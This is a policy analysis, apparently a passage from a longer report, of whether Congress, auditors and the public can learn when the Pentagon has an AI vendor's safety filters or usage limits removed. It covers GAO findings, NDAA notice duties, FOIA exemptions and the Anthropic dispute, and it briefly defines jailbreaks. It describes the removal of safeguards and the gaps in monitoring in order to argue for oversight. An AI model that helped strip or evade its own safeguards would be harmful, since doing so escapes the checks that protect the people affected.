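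The auditors surveyed officials on ten projects, including tools for recognising targets and processing surveillance. NPR reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But monitoring after deployment is the part of Responsible AI most likely to catch an override, because a filter that is present during testing can be removed later.

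The tenets are not binding in the way a department instruction is. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described them to NPR as a memo that the department had signalled people should follow. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that the office promoting them had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were still incomplete in April. A council meant to help the services solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

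More staff would not necessarily help a vendor, because the meaning of Responsible AI has changed. GAO read Hegseth's January 2026 strategy as making the demand for models without restrictive usage policies part of Responsible AI. On that reading, an official who removes a vendor's restriction is carrying out the policy, and a reviewer who measures the project against that policy has no reason to object.

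The older principles are still useful. One of them, traceability, calls for auditable methods and documentation, and removing a safeguard without a record would be hard to reconcile with it. Directive 3000.09 applies the principles to AI in weapons. But the traceability principle does not specify which changes a programme manager should record, and the office best placed to specify them has three people.

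### The assessments that section 1533 requires

Congress ordered a more systematic check in December 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1533 of the act requires a cross-functional team to write one framework for assessing AI models across the department. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security, and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The chief digital and AI officer leads the team, which must also set up a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI.

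The framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the department has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues pointed out that developers release new frontier models many times a year, so the models in use when the law passed may be out of use long before anyone assesses them. They also noted that terms such as "governance structures" are undefined, which gives the department wide discretion. Because Hegseth's strategy allows more risk than the statute does, Kraus thought the framework might put less emphasis on safety than its text suggests.

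The definition of a major system leaves a larger gap, because it covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department and excludes those used solely for research, development or testing. A general chatbot on GenAI.mil should easily meet the threshold, but a model with few refusals, built for a small intelligence cell or a team planning strikes, could easily fall below it. Basumallik and colleagues made the more general point that the most powerful systems, in the most consequential uses, may have only a handful of users. The number of users is a poor measure of how much harm a system can do, although it is simple to count and Congress presumably wanted to keep the task manageable. The same section already requires the team to set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use.

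It is also unclear whether an assessed system needs a new assessment when it changes. If the team treats a model with its safeguards removed as a new use needing approval, section 1533 could become the first check that an override reliably triggers. The original assessment would stand if the team treats the change as routine maintenance. The team could settle this by adding a sentence or two to the framework, without new legislation.

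Section 1512 of the same law requires a cybersecurity policy that covers jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions. A soldier who used a jailbreak might therefore trigger a security inquiry, while a senior official who ordered the restriction removed would not, even though the model might end up behaving the same way.

### What programme offices have to write down

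An inspector can examine only what a programme office recorded at the time. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) of Purdue University tested how much the purchasing rules would require an office to record about AI. They studied the software acquisition pathway, the department's main route for buying software, which favours short development cycles and frequent releases.

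They invented two programmes, one using AI and one using conventional software, and broke each into the steps a programme office would go through. They then followed both through the planning phase, in which an office must write strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. At each point where the office had to produce a document or make a decision, they judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for what AI needs. They consulted about 20 documents for these rules, from binding instructions to optional guidance.

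The pathway handled security and incremental software delivery well. It was weaker on tracking model versions and their origins, deciding when to retrain, and detecting drift in performance. Lugo and Davis found that the controls for human oversight are in supplementary documents, outside the forms and decisions that a programme office must complete. Each office interprets these controls for itself, with inconsistent results. A manager could complete every required document without recording who must approve the model's output or what would happen if someone removed the approval step.

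The study was an exercise on paper, and a real office might do better or worse than its instructions. It used the rules as they stood in November 2025, before Hegseth's strategy and NSPM-11. It also concentrated on planning, whereas an override may come years later. Still, if the planning documents never mention a safeguard, a later auditor has no baseline for noticing that it is missing. Lugo and Davis recommended adding a branch for AI to the existing pathway and amending its standard documents, which would be a much smaller reform than creating a separate process.

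The department already requires this kind of record for software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* described an instruction, in force since 8 September, under which software teams must log the models, versions and significant datasets they use to write or test code. The AI services they use must also let designated authorities audit and monitor them. The instruction governs the use of AI to produce software, so it would not cover an analyst who uses Claude to study targets. Extending this log to operational models would supply much of the change record that the published vendor contracts lack.

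### Inspectors outside the chain of command

The department's inspector general is best placed to investigate a particular override. The office can open an inquiry on its own initiative or after a complaint, and its staff can work with classified material. An OpenAI engineer at a military command who saw a forbidden use could report it to the inspector general, even if the engineer's colleagues lacked the clearances to hear about it. In a November 2024 evaluation of how well the department's AI office governed and bought AI, the inspector general made two recommendations. The AI office had satisfied one by publication and agreed to act on the other.

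That evaluation came before the dispute with Anthropic and concerned the management of AI in general. An investigation of an override would be more sensitive, and the inspector general's independence is limited. The law allows the secretary of defense to stop an inquiry that touches on operational plans, intelligence or certain other security matters, though Congress must then be told. The president can dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025. The inspector general also looks mainly for waste, abuse and breaches of law or policy. If an agency removed a safety restriction with the vendor's consent, under a policy that favours removal, the inspector general might find nothing to report.

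GAO is more independent of the department because it answers to Congress. Its inquiries usually begin with a committee request or a legislative requirement and normally end in a public report, but they are slow. The October 2026 review of Responsible AI began with a provision in a 2024 Senate committee report, and in the meantime the department adopted a new AI strategy and excluded a major supplier. GAO can tell Congress that a system of oversight is weak, but it is unlikely to detect an override while the finding could still affect the operation.

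Auditors also have trouble finding out what AI the department uses. GAO noted in a 2025 review of generative AI that federal agencies must generally keep an inventory of their AI uses, but that the Defense Department is exempt. In January 2026 GAO reported that the department and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, which could cover contract terms and testing requirements. GAO had examined 13 purchases in depth, and the agencies accepted its recommendations. Until the department acts on them, an office negotiating the removal of a filter may not know that another office has already done so, or what went wrong.

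Many AI purchases are made through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules, so auditors cannot assume they have the usual rights to inspect a contractor's books. For larger prototype agreements, 10 U.S.C. 4022 generally requires a clause that lets GAO examine the records of the parties and of other companies that help carry out the work, which could include a partner such as Palantir as well as the model's developer. The statute exempts some companies with no recent history of government audits, among other exceptions, and a senior contracting official can waive the clause in the public interest. The clause covers company records, so to obtain prompts and logs held on the department's own classified systems, GAO would have to rely on its general right to information from agencies, which agencies have often resisted in intelligence matters.

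The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five seats, reviews whether the government's counterterrorism work respects privacy and civil liberties. It could therefore examine some surveillance of Americans, the subject of Anthropic's other limit. If a defence agency used a model to search commercial data for terrorism suspects, the board could ask for the records and publish what it was able to declassify. The same search for another purpose, such as tracking protesters, could fall outside its remit. The board needs three members to act as a body, but it was left with one after Trump removed three in January 2025. Its usefulness as a check on military AI therefore depends on whether the president and the Senate fill its seats.

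## What Congress must be told

Congress requires several kinds of reports on military AI, but removing a vendor's limit does not trigger any of them. Lawmakers learn of an override through official channels only when it coincides with something else the department must report, such as a waiver for an autonomous weapon. When a vendor quietly agrees to remove a limit, there is usually no such event to report.

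Most of the duties to report to Congress come from the NDAA, the defence policy law that Congress passes every year. Most of the reports go to the "congressional defense committees", which are the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and the Senate.

### The duties in force

Congress has asked the department for information about Directive 3000.09 in each of the last three NDAAs. Basumallik and colleagues see this as Congress building on its earlier requirements as autonomous weapons became a bigger issue. Two other statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, require notices when the department excludes a supplier as a supply chain risk.

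| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2026 NDAA, section 1061 | A waiver of Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after the waiver | Reasons, the weapon or technology, expected duration | Defence committees |
| FY2024 NDAA briefing | A change to Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after the change | What changed and why | Defence committees |
| FY2025 NDAA report | None (periodic) | Every year until the end of 2029 | Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including any under a waiver | Defence committees |
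| 10 U.S.C. 3252 notice | A decision to exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems | Before the department uses the power | The internal recommendation, a summary of the risk assessment, and why milder measures would not do | Defence committees, plus the intelligence committees for intelligence systems |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713 notice | A similar decision under a law that covers all federal agencies | Before the agency uses the power, or afterwards in urgent cases | The internal recommendation, a summary of the supplier's response, and why milder measures would not do | A wider group of committees and the party leaders in both chambers |

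The section 1061 notice must be in writing and unclassified, although the department may attach a classified annex, so members can discuss the main facts with staff who have no clearance. The department must also say how long it expects a waiver to last. The weakness is that it does not have to send a second notice if the waiver lasts longer. Basumallik and colleagues recommend an update whenever that happens, and regular updates on waivers with no end date, because the annual reports might not include waivers from earlier years.

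The briefing duty may already have been triggered. If the department has quietly issued the revision of the directive that President Trump ordered in June, it should have briefed the defence committees within 30 days. They would learn from that briefing how much scrutiny a future weapon will get, but not whether anyone has removed a vendor's limit from an existing one.

The notices about excluded suppliers come closest to covering vendor limits. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department excluded Claude "after Anthropic refused to relax contractual prohibitions" on its use. The department had to notify Congress because it was using a power to exclude suppliers. None of the duties in the table would have applied if Anthropic had dropped both prohibitions in February, so Congress is not entitled to notice when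 a vendor gives up its limits and keeps the contract.

Two other duties in the FY2026 NDAA concern general policy. The team writing the department's framework for assessing AI models must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each major milestone, so members can ask at each briefing how the framework will treat a model with its safeguards removed. Section 1535 created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The report must include a strategy for the "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" that keep human decision-making in place and prevent misuse of advanced AI.

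A serious report along those lines could explain when the department thinks a vendor's limit should be overridden. Basumallik and colleagues were cautious about the prospects. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before the report is due. At the end of June, no public document showed whether it had been set up.

### A filter relaxed for intelligence analysis

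Suppose a defence intelligence unit uses a commercial AI model to study people it suspects of smuggling weapons. A filter blocks requests to merge a named person's movements, finances and contacts into a single profile. The vendor relaxes the filter at the unit's request, and analysts start building profiles. No weapon system is involved, and nobody has asked for a waiver.

Section 1061 does not apply without a waiver. The briefing duty does not apply either, because the directive has not changed. The annual report covers only lethal autonomous weapons. The department has not excluded the vendor, so it does not have to give a supply chain notice. The briefings on the assessment framework describe its progress and would not normally mention one unit's filter.

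The National Security Act of 1947 requires the heads of intelligence agencies, including those inside the Defense Department, to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant ones they are still planning. A large new profiling programme might well count as significant, but the agency makes that judgment itself, and it could reasonably conclude that a software setting does not qualify. Even if it reported the programme, it could describe the purpose and the targets without mentioning that a filter had once blocked this use of the AI system.

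So ordinarily no notice is required, and changing the details usually makes little difference. If the profiles were of Americans and the work broke the law, the president would have to ensure that the intelligence committees were told promptly. But that duty would not apply if the unit bought the data commercially and its lawyers considered the analysis legal, which is the situation Anthropic was worried about. If commanders then used a profile in a raid or strike, other statutes could require written notice to the defence committees within 48 hours, as they do for certain sensitive operations, including some in cyberspace. That notice would concern the operation and need not name the model used to plan it.

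The department's choice of label can also determine which committee is informed. Officials may label the same analysis as intelligence work or as support for a military operation. If they choose the second label, the intelligence committees may not be entitled to a report. The defence committees would then have jurisdiction, but no specific notice to expect.

The vendor in this example knows what happened because it changed the filter. It could tell a member of Congress, as far as its contract and the secrecy rules allow. But a vendor that has agreed to a customer's request has little reason to complain about it to the customer's overseers.

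### What lawmakers heard in March 2026

The exclusion of Anthropic was the first well-known case in which these notices mattered to an AI developer. Hegseth announced the designation on social media days before putting it in writing, so members could read about it before any formal notice could have reached them. According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, one under each statute. The department owed the committees separate notices, with its internal recommendations and a discussion of the milder measures it had considered.

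It is unclear how much of that material the committees received in March. The discussion of milder measures would have been the most valuable part. The department had an obvious alternative to a designation, which was to stop buying Claude and use another model, and a proper notice would have had to explain why that was not enough. (Judge Lin later set aside the section 3252 designation partly on procedural grounds, as Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis of the issues for Congress, noted.)

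Even a complete notice would have left out much of what a committee needs to judge an override. Neither statute requires the department to disclose how it had been using the product, whether the vendor's limits had ever delayed a mission, or what terms the replacement supplier had accepted. The notice is also poorly suited to a contract dispute, because federal law defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. The department therefore had to present a disagreement over usage terms as such a risk.

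On 5 March a group of former officials and policy experts, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, also wrote to lawmakers expressing "serious concern". The group argued, according to Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk 'effective immediately'* (2026), that Congress had meant the power for companies beholden to foreign adversaries and that using it on an American firm set a dangerous precedent. The signatories had long experience of how such powers normally work, but as former officials they were poorly placed to tell Congress what the department was doing with Claude.

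Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, called the designation "a dangerous misuse" the same day. She sits on both the armed services and the intelligence committees, so few members are better placed to receive a classified notice of either kind. Her public objection did not stop the exclusion, which suggests that telling Congress about a decision changes little unless members are able and willing to use their other powers.

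### Letters, hearings and money

A letter from an individual member has no legal force. Senator Warren's July letter asked the department what it tells Congress about its use of AI, but she wrote as a member of the minority party and could not compel an answer. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth in March to request a staff briefing on the AI Futures Steering Committee within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues thought that sustained interest from even one or a few members could keep such a subject among the department's priorities. That is probably right for a committee that officials have neglected, but members' interest is less likely to make officials share information they would rather withhold.

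Committees have stronger tools, because they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. At a hearing, members can publicly question a company's leaders about its past statements. On 3 December, for example, Banks confronted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with his earlier criticism of a bill on chip sales, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An AI vendor might be able to tell a committee less about an override. Amodei has said that he does not know whether the military used Claude in a particular strike. A committee would therefore need to question the department's own officials, largely in closed session, and ask for the logs.

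This will become easier when Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that they have pledged intense oversight of the Pentagon, including contracts from the first two years of the Trump administration. Anthropic's exclusion and the agreements with OpenAI and Google all fall within that period. Legal 500 also expected large changes in the membership and leadership of the defence committees, so some of the members asking questions will be new to the subject.

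Congress can also withhold money, increasingly from officials' travel budgets. One section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the version the armed services committee reported on 15 June, would let the Office of the Secretary of Defense spend only half of its travel money until it issues instructions on commercial purchasing. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate committee's bill has a similar restriction tied to reports on software buying.

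Such a penalty works best for a report with a fixed date, like an annual report, because the committee's staff can see when it is late. If the department fails to send notice of an event, the committee may never learn that it happened.

Congress can use the same power much more forcefully by refusing money for a particular activity. Senator Tammy Duckworth and other Democrats proposed an amendment to end funding for the Iran war unless Congress authorises it. Congress could likewise forbid the department to spend money on analysing bulk commercial data about Americans. That would turn one of Anthropic's two limits into law, so an "any lawful use" clause would no longer permit that analysis.

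### The proposals for fiscal year 2027

The next NDAA may add to the reporting duties, though its text was still unsettled in early December. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, largely along party lines, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a different bill in June by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. That bill stalled on 14 July, when a motion to begin debate failed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributed this to the war with Iran, so the vote is weak evidence of senators' views on the AI provisions.

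Leaders of the two chambers have since negotiated directly. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a combined package that would fund the government and might include the NDAA. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, quoted him saying that a text would have to be out that weekend. No agreed text was public by 4 December, so the committee and House drafts are only a guide to what may become law. Eastland pointed out that the White House often lobbies for changes at this stage, and that lobbying backed by the White House removed a measure on AI chips from last year's bill.

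Both chambers want a central record of AI failures. Under section 1502 of the House bill, the department would collect reports of AI incidents and weaknesses, study them for patterns and send the defence committees an annual report from 2027 to 2031. An incident includes a system operating "outside authorized parameters or approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails". This is the closest any of the proposals comes to a report about a missing safeguard. A soldier who bypassed a filter without permission could cause a reportable incident. But if a senior official had ordered the filter off, the model would be operating within its "approved" guardrails and there might be nothing to report.

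The House programme would still help in other ways. It would have to include a way to get logs and model information to investigators quickly, and contractors' and subcontractors' staff could report problems through a protected channel. The department could not punish a company or a person "on the basis of that report alone", though an official could cite an additional reason. The rule would not have protected the Anthropic executive whose question Michael complained about, because the executive put that question to a software vendor.

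The annual report must describe individual incidents only where a member of the US armed forces was killed or hurt. An AI error that killed civilians would appear in the totals, and perhaps in the summary of trends, but the department would not have to describe it. The House bill includes a separate request for a report on the investigation into civilian harm at Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, apparently the Iranian school that a US strike hit on the first day of the war. Congress usually deals with a single disaster through a request like this, which it can make only if the disaster is already public.

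The Senate committee's bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If users removed a limit and the model then did exactly what they wanted, the case would not obviously fit any of those categories.

The chambers differ on autonomous weapons mainly in how much they would leave to the department. The House would tell the department to revise its own policies, and section 1524 would extend those policies to software that supports decisions about using force, including planning and "target development". The extended policies would cover the reported use of Claude to identify targets in Iran, which the present directive probably does not cover.

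The new policies would have to cover traceability and "material changes" to software and models, although the House mentions those changes mainly because it wants the department to field updated systems quickly. The department would then report twice a year until the end of 2032 on the systems and uses it had reviewed, and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. The unit in the filter example would still not have to be reported on unless its analysis was used in decisions about force.

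The Senate committee's bill would write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law, so the department could no longer weaken the review by rewriting a directive. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, and that the system keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Those records would help anyone who later had to work out whether a safeguard was active. The bill would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Gillibrand had proposed in her own bill.

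The Senate approach also has practical problems. It relies on the department's operational testing office to check that systems work under realistic conditions, but the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. If the final text ended waivers of the senior review, there would be little left to report in the section 1061 notice, although a strict rule with no waivers would be better than a notice.

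Anthropic's surveillance limit has received less attention. The Senate text follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Arms Control Association found less specific about domestic surveillance than the other bills Democratic senators had proposed. Yet the law is most likely to have a gap on surveillance, because autonomous weapons at least face a review under existing policy.

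The Senate bill would also require the department to report other transaction agreements publicly, in the same way as ordinary contracts. Congress could then more easily see which AI agreements exist, but not their terms on filters.

One proposal would help vendors more directly. The House bill would reportedly bar designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. None of the section titles in the June text describes such a bar, although section 1801, on information about supply chain risk, or section 1804, on the council that coordinates exclusions across the government, could contain one. The House could also have added it on the floor in July. Vendors would be unwise to count on the bar until it appears in a published text.

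If the bar becomes law, vendors should have less to fear from refusing the department's terms. The department could still buy from another company, but it could not so easily cut the vendor off from other military contractors. It might give a different reason for doing so, such as doubts about the vendor's reliability, and a court would then have to decide what the real motive was. Congress would not learn anything from the bar about vendors that accept the terms.

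### Whether Congress should ask for more

The simplest reform would be a requirement to report removed limits, modelled on section 1061. The department would tell the committees which kind of use a vendor had restricted, what replaced the restriction, who approved the change and how long it would last. Supporters can point out that the committees hear about waivers of the department's own rules, but no one is required to tell them when a developer's warning about its product stops having effect.

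Congress should be told when a vendor's limit is lifted if that limit covers a possible gap in the law, such as mass analysis of commercial data. Congress could better decide whether to close the gap if it knew whether anyone was using it. Many other limits do not warrant a notice, because Congress makes the law and a vendor's limit on a lawful use is only a company's preference. For example, a commercial filter that blocks questions about explosives is plainly unsuitable for a bomb-disposal unit, and Congress does not need to hear that someone turned it off.

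Reporting also takes time. The House bill would abolish about 40 existing reporting requirements, by Field's count. Basumallik and colleagues, who favour more information for Congress, warned about the demands on officials. Developers adjust filters constantly, and notices of every adjustment would take a long time to write and nobody would read them. The duty would have to cover only changes that allow a whole category of use the vendor had blocked or prohibited. There are probably few of these in a year. If officials recorded such changes when they made them, they could copy most of the report from those records.

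The secrecy objection is harder to dismiss, because an adversary who learned that a model now helps with a certain kind of operation would learn something about American methods, and every additional reader increases the chance of a leak. But the committees already receive far more sensitive material, and section 1061 shows how to divide a notice between an open part and a classified annex. Secrecy's larger effect is to limit what a notice can achieve, because a member who reads about an override in a classified annex cannot discuss it with voters, an injured person's lawyer or, in most cases, the vendor.

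Delay is a serious concern if Congress wants to approve changes in advance, because a commander may need a model to work within hours. It is much less of a concern if Congress receives a report a month later, though officials might still hesitate to remove a limit if they knew they would have to explain it to a committee. The department would see that hesitation as a drawback of reporting, and the emphasis on speed in Hegseth's strategy suggests it would be a serious one. Members who want the report want it partly because it would make officials a little more hesitant.

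A periodic report would probably work better than a notice for each event, because the department would have to make a statement even when it claimed to have removed no limits. An official might forget to send a notice, or decide that a change was too small to need one, but would find it harder to sign a false statement. If the twice-yearly report in the House bill survives the negotiations, Congress could add removed limits to it in one sentence, but would also need to extend the report to intelligence work unconnected to the use of force.

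## What the public can find out

Members of the public have no right to see the notices that go to Congress, but they can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 law that applies to federal agencies and not to private companies. Someone who wants to know whether a defence agency has removed a limit on an AI model must ask the agency, because the developer has no duty to answer. The law covers only records that already exist, so if nobody recorded the removal, a search will find nothing, and officials don't have to write an explanation for the person asking.

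### How a request proceeds

A requester writes to the office that probably holds the records and describes them closely enough for an official to find them. In the Defense Department, finding the right office can take more than one try. The journalist Joseph Cox, in *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064*, asked the Office of the Secretary of Defense for the paperwork behind an award to the AI company Scale AI after the Navy told him to look there. The page that tracks his request listed it as awaiting a response, with an estimated completion date of April 2025. Cox had an award number, which a person asking about a changed safeguard usually lacks. That person would do better to request contract amendments and orders to change a model's settings than records of "overrides", a word that officials may never have used.

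The agency has 20 working days to reply, plus ten more in unusual circumstances, though big requests often take far longer. A requester can ask for faster handling by showing a "compelling need", which for a journalist or advocacy group means an urgent need to inform the public about something the government is doing. The non-profit Protect Democracy sent four requests of this kind to four offices, including the Treasury, on 7 August and had sued by 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the government's current rules for overseeing frontier AI. None of the offices is a defence agency, but the case shows how quickly a group with its own lawyers can get a dispute before a judge.

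Once officials have made a reasonable search, they decide what to withhold. Four of the law's nine exemptions matter most for military AI.

Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act covers properly classified information. It will usually protect the name of the unit using a model and the purpose of the work. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if the answer would reveal classified information, and a request about the safety filters on one intelligence unit's model could easily get that reply. Judges can review classification decisions but usually defer to the officials who made them.

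Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers commercial information that a company customarily keeps private, and a developer could plausibly argue that its filter design qualifies. The department normally has to consult a company before releasing material it submitted, and the company can sue to stop the release. A vendor that agreed to drop a safety restriction therefore has some influence over whether the public learns of it.

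Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold information that another statute protects. One such statute, 10 U.S.C. 4021, governs other transaction agreements. It protects proposals, along with any business plans and technical information that companies submit in confidence while seeking an award. The protection lasts five years, by which time few of today's models will still be in use.

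Exemption 5 protects advice and drafts that officials exchange before a decision. A memorandum arguing for the removal of a filter could stay secret, but the final order should be released unless another exemption applies. Drafts the department has shown to a vendor are harder to withhold under Exemption 5, because it covers communications within and between agencies. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to outsiders pursuing their own interests. So the disputed OpenAI draft that mentioned "minimal refusal rates" might have been releasable even if officials had noticed that it was a draft.

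Officials must release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A requester who thinks they have withheld too much has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, and can then sue in a federal district court. If the agency misses its first deadline, the requester can sue without appealing. Gibson's *American Oversight v. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* summarises a typical complaint. The plaintiff alleged that several agencies had searched inadequately for records of their dealings with Palantir and wrongly withheld them, and it asked for the documents, an injunction and its legal fees.

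In court, the agency must justify withholding each document, usually in an index that lists the documents and the exemption claimed for each. Even if the plaintiff loses, the index can help later requesters. For example, it might show that officials amended a contract on a certain date, and someone could then request that amendment.

### What requests have produced so far

The Intercept's lawsuit has produced the most information about the military AI agreements of 2025 and 2026. The Intercept's reporters, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, obtained more than 400 pages on the department's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

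All four agreements allowed the companies to receive "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats", along with test data for military uses, to help them develop better products. A company that cannot see any prompts may therefore still have a fair idea of what the military wants its model for. But nothing in the published passages lets a company use a briefing to check whether the department is keeping to its terms.

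The pages contain much less about safeguards. The companies and the department added new deliverables as they amended the agreements, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

Even released documents can be misleading. After the confusion over the "minimal refusal rates" draft, Pentagon official Trevor Tiedeman promised The Intercept a full account of how the document had got through several layers of review, but then stopped answering. OpenAI did not supply the final contract either, so outsiders cannot check the two denials against it.

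Other requesters have had less success. The Air Force Research Laboratory answered a request about a generative AI project, for which it had paid a company more than $100,000, with many fully redacted pages, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages of Redactions*. In April 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union sued the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence for records on the NSA's use of AI and its effect on Americans' civil rights (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief*), a subject close to that of Anthropic's surveillance limit. *Journalist Says Government Can't Defend Withholding FOIA AI Documents*, from the legal news service Mealey's, described a dispute over 5,000 documents that the department concedes are covered by a journalist's request but has not released.

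FOIA requests have worked reasonably well for finding out what a contract says, some months after signing. No request has yet produced a clear record of a safeguard that the department changed or switched off.

### Contract databases

The department also publishes a daily list of large new awards without being asked. The public learned of OpenAI's $200 million prototype agreement from this list in June 2025, DefenseScoop reported. These announcements give each award's price and general purpose, but not the uses the vendor has prohibited.

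The databases can be misleading even about the price. HigherGov, a commercial site that tracks government contracts, lists the same OpenAI agreement with a potential value of $1,999,999, about a hundredth of the announced figure. One change extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. An outsider could tell from that entry that the parties had changed something, but not whether the change affected a safety limit.

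Other transaction agreements are harder to find than ordinary contracts. They do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site, because they fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. The journalist Jack Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, made one such agreement with OpenAI in October 2025, for $3.5 million. HigherGov's entry describes it only as "AI platform training".

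That agreement was in effect on 2 March 2026, when OpenAI announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services under the new deal. The agreement is compatible with that announcement, since Cyber Command is a military command and the agreement may have covered only lessons. But the same officer has traditionally led both Cyber Command and the NSA, so readers of OpenAI's statement would have wanted to know about the agreement.

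GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the department committed more than $18 billion through these agreements in fiscal year 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016. In March 2025 Hegseth made them the default for programmes on the department's software pathway. GAO warned that the agreements could reduce accountability and transparency. About half the prototype money goes through consortia, groups of companies that a management firm runs on the government's behalf, and the data often lists the management firm as the vendor. A search for an AI developer's name could therefore miss such work, although OpenAI's two agreements were direct awards.

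The underlying data has also become harder to access. The Federal Procurement Data System, which does include other transactions, began redirecting visitors in late February 2026 to a site that requires a login, and Poulson reported new limits on automated searches. Defence data appears after a 90-day delay, according to GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use*, so an amendment signed on 27 February might not show up until late May. Some of the data is also false. A security researcher inserted two fictitious $1 subcontracts for OpenAI to show that it was possible, and Poulson found them still on display.

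The Senate committee's proposal to treat other transactions like ordinary contracts in public reporting should close the gap on USAspending.gov. Sensitive awards could still be hidden, because ordinary contracts have their own secrecy exceptions. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* reports that officials deleted entries for roughly $200 million of AI surveillance work, including a $142 million contract under Project Maven, the department's programme for analysing drone and satellite imagery. When Poulson asked why, a defence official cited national security exceptions in the procurement rules that the Senate proposal would copy.

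### Inventories of AI uses

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. These inventories do not list individual uses by the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, and the government-wide rules exclude national security systems at every agency. A citizen can therefore look up a civilian agency's chatbot but not the model that a combatant command uses to study targets.

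In 2024 the White House budget office issued guidance that partly filled this gap. The office asked for totals covering many of the uses that agencies did not have to list individually. Civilian agencies that waived a required safety practice also had to publish a summary of the waiver and the reason for it. The Trump administration replaced this guidance in April 2025. The waiver summaries covered the government's own safety rules, not a vendor's, but the same format would work well for overrides of a vendor's limits.

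### Court files, company statements and leaks

The public has learned more about the Anthropic dispute from litigation than from FOIA. When a company challenges an agency's decision in court, the agency usually has to give the court the administrative record, which is the set of documents it based the decision on. In this case the record included the emails Amodei and Michael exchanged over three months, and the four-page memorandum of 2 March in which Michael set out the risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. Anthropic did not see the documents behind the formal determination until after it had sued.

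Because the emails and the memorandum came out together, outsiders could compare them. In his memorandum, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later, on the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." An outsider with only the memorandum could not have known that the talks were continuing, let alone going well.

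The record also showed that a State Department message had told staff, on the president's instructions, to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". It showed too that Hegseth's letters to the congressional committees did not describe the milder measures the department had considered, although the notice to Congress is supposed to cover them.

Court files are a seriously limited source of information about overrides because they contain only what the parties need for their argument. The argument here was over the exclusion, and the record does not show how the military used Claude. Court files also exist only if somebody sues. Anthropic sued because it had lost its government business, whereas a vendor that accepts the department's terms has nothing to sue about.

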